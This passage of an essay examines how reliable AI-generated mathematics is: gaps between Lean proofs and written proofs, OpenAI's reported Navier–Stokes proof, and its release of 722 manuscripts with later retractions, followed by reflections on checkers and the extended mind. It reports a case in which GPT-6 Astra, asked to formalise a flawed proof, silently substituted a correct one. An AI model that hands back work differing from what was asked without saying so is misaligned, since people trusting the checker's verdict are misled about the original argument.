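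Translation can also go wrong between a formal proof and the written proof that accompanies it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, tested this with a false proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The false proof factorises the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 when *x* is 0, although the polynomial equals 1 there. They asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean. The model instead found the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid proof. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted it might have thought the written proof was sound.

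Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's best-known result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems is whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, OpenAI's AI agents took about 88 hours to reach the result and another 17 to write and check it in Lean. In one mismatch, a lemma in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, but the closest theorem in the Lean code needs five, so the Lean theorem proves less than the paper claims.

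They say that Lean's approval doesn't show the written proof is right, not that the proof is wrong. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs. So the discrepancy casts more doubt on what mathematicians can learn from the paper than on whether the theorem is true. Mathematicians have to compare the formal statement and its definitions with what they meant before trusting the theorem, and check the whole written argument before trusting that too.

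Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to predict whether any given program will ever stop. No machine can do that in every case. But like the results on NP-hardness, this claim concerns the hardest cases, so a mathematician may still be able to check a one-page statement.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

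OpenAI's next release shows why it matters whether a result has been through a checker. On 6 October 2026, the company published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports. About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and warns that some results without Lean proofs may contain errors, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports.

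Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes how a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. The error resembles the dropped carry in Turing's sum, and Lean could not have accepted the faulty argument. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, sometimes to repair a proof or correct a claim.

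A calculation with made-up numbers shows why errors are likely when a model attempts so many hard problems. Suppose it solves 340 of the 4,000, gives a wrong proof for each of the rest, and the selection process lets through 1% of the wrong proofs. The release would then contain about 37 wrong results out of 377, or one in ten. That share would be lower if the model more often reported that it had not found a proof.

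Outside mathematicians have so far reported on only a small part of the collection. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. The independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted about the release stressed its involvement was not an endorsement.

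Poor writing makes a proof harder to check. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee reports that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible, and said that as a journal editor he would have binned it. Lean can verify a proof that nobody understands, but an unreadable paper without a Lean proof is almost impossible to check.

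It is also hard to tell how reliable the model is on its own. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland responds that people should treat such claims as unverified until they can use the model and replicate the results. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without those failures, outsiders can't work out how often its proofs are right before anyone selects the best ones.

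### Where no checker exists

Even in mathematics, a proof checker determines only whether a proof is valid, not whether the result is new or important, or whether the paper credits earlier work. The results in OpenAI's August release all had Lean proofs, but experts told Scientific American that the papers for two of the most exciting ones used existing ideas without properly citing them.

Most uses of human concepts have no tool like Lean to check them. No program can prove that someone would mind being compared to a winter's day, or that a poem is ironic. Translating a question for a tool also takes interpretation. Someone has to decide whether the broken eggs call for subtraction, or whether a formal statement captures what a mathematician meant, and no rule settles every such case.

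The usual substitute is a second opinion, which helps less. Suppose 20% of proposed answers are right, as before, and a reviewer passes 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Then about 43% of the accepted answers are right, or 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24). Requiring approval from a second, independent reviewer with the same accuracy would raise this to 69%. But if the second reviewer shares the first one's bias and makes exactly the same mistakes, the figure stays at 43%.

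Choosing goals is harder still, because a checker needs a standard and here the standard itself is in question. A program can check whether a new hospital rota shortens waiting times. But people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about whether shorter waits are worth more night shifts for the nurses. If "right" means what those affected would accept after thinking it over, the only way to check is to ask them, and they have human limits too.

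Tools can remove almost all errors of calculation and proof, but errors of judgement may remain. A machine's judgement could still be better than a person's, but any improvement would have to come from the model itself, for example through better training or internal debiasing.

### One mind or a mind with help?

Someone might grant all this and still say that a thinker with a calculator is a limited mind with help, just as a short person on a ladder is still short.

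In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that the mind can extend beyond the skull. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. To visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address, while Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers think Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. He always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts what he reads there without further thought. He also wrote down the address because he accepted it as true at the time.

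Critics such as Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply that a tool doesn't become part of a mind just because the mind depends on it. Otto's notebook stores ink marks, which he has to read and interpret as he would anyone else's notes.

A calculator built into a language model meets Clark and Chalmers' test for being part of the mind fairly well. It is always available, and its output arrives as tokens in the same context window as the model's own intermediate steps. A proof checker fits less well, because its verdict is meant to override the model's. But people also check their own work, for example by adding a column of figures again from the bottom up, and we don't usually think a separate mind does this checking.

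If the tool counts as part of the mind, then a thinker with human concepts and a built-in calculator is a single mind that adds quickly and accurately. Such a mind would refute the claim that human concepts always bring human slowness and carelessness in arithmetic. If the tool doesn't count, the same machine is a mind that adds slowly and uses a fast calculator. On either description, the machine has the same concept of two, including its associations with couples and dominoes, and gets the same number of sums wrong.

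Whichever description we choose, we have to apply it to people as well. People use paper for long multiplication, and mathematicians rely on notation, libraries and colleagues. If we include these aids when we judge people, we should include the calculator when we judge the machine.
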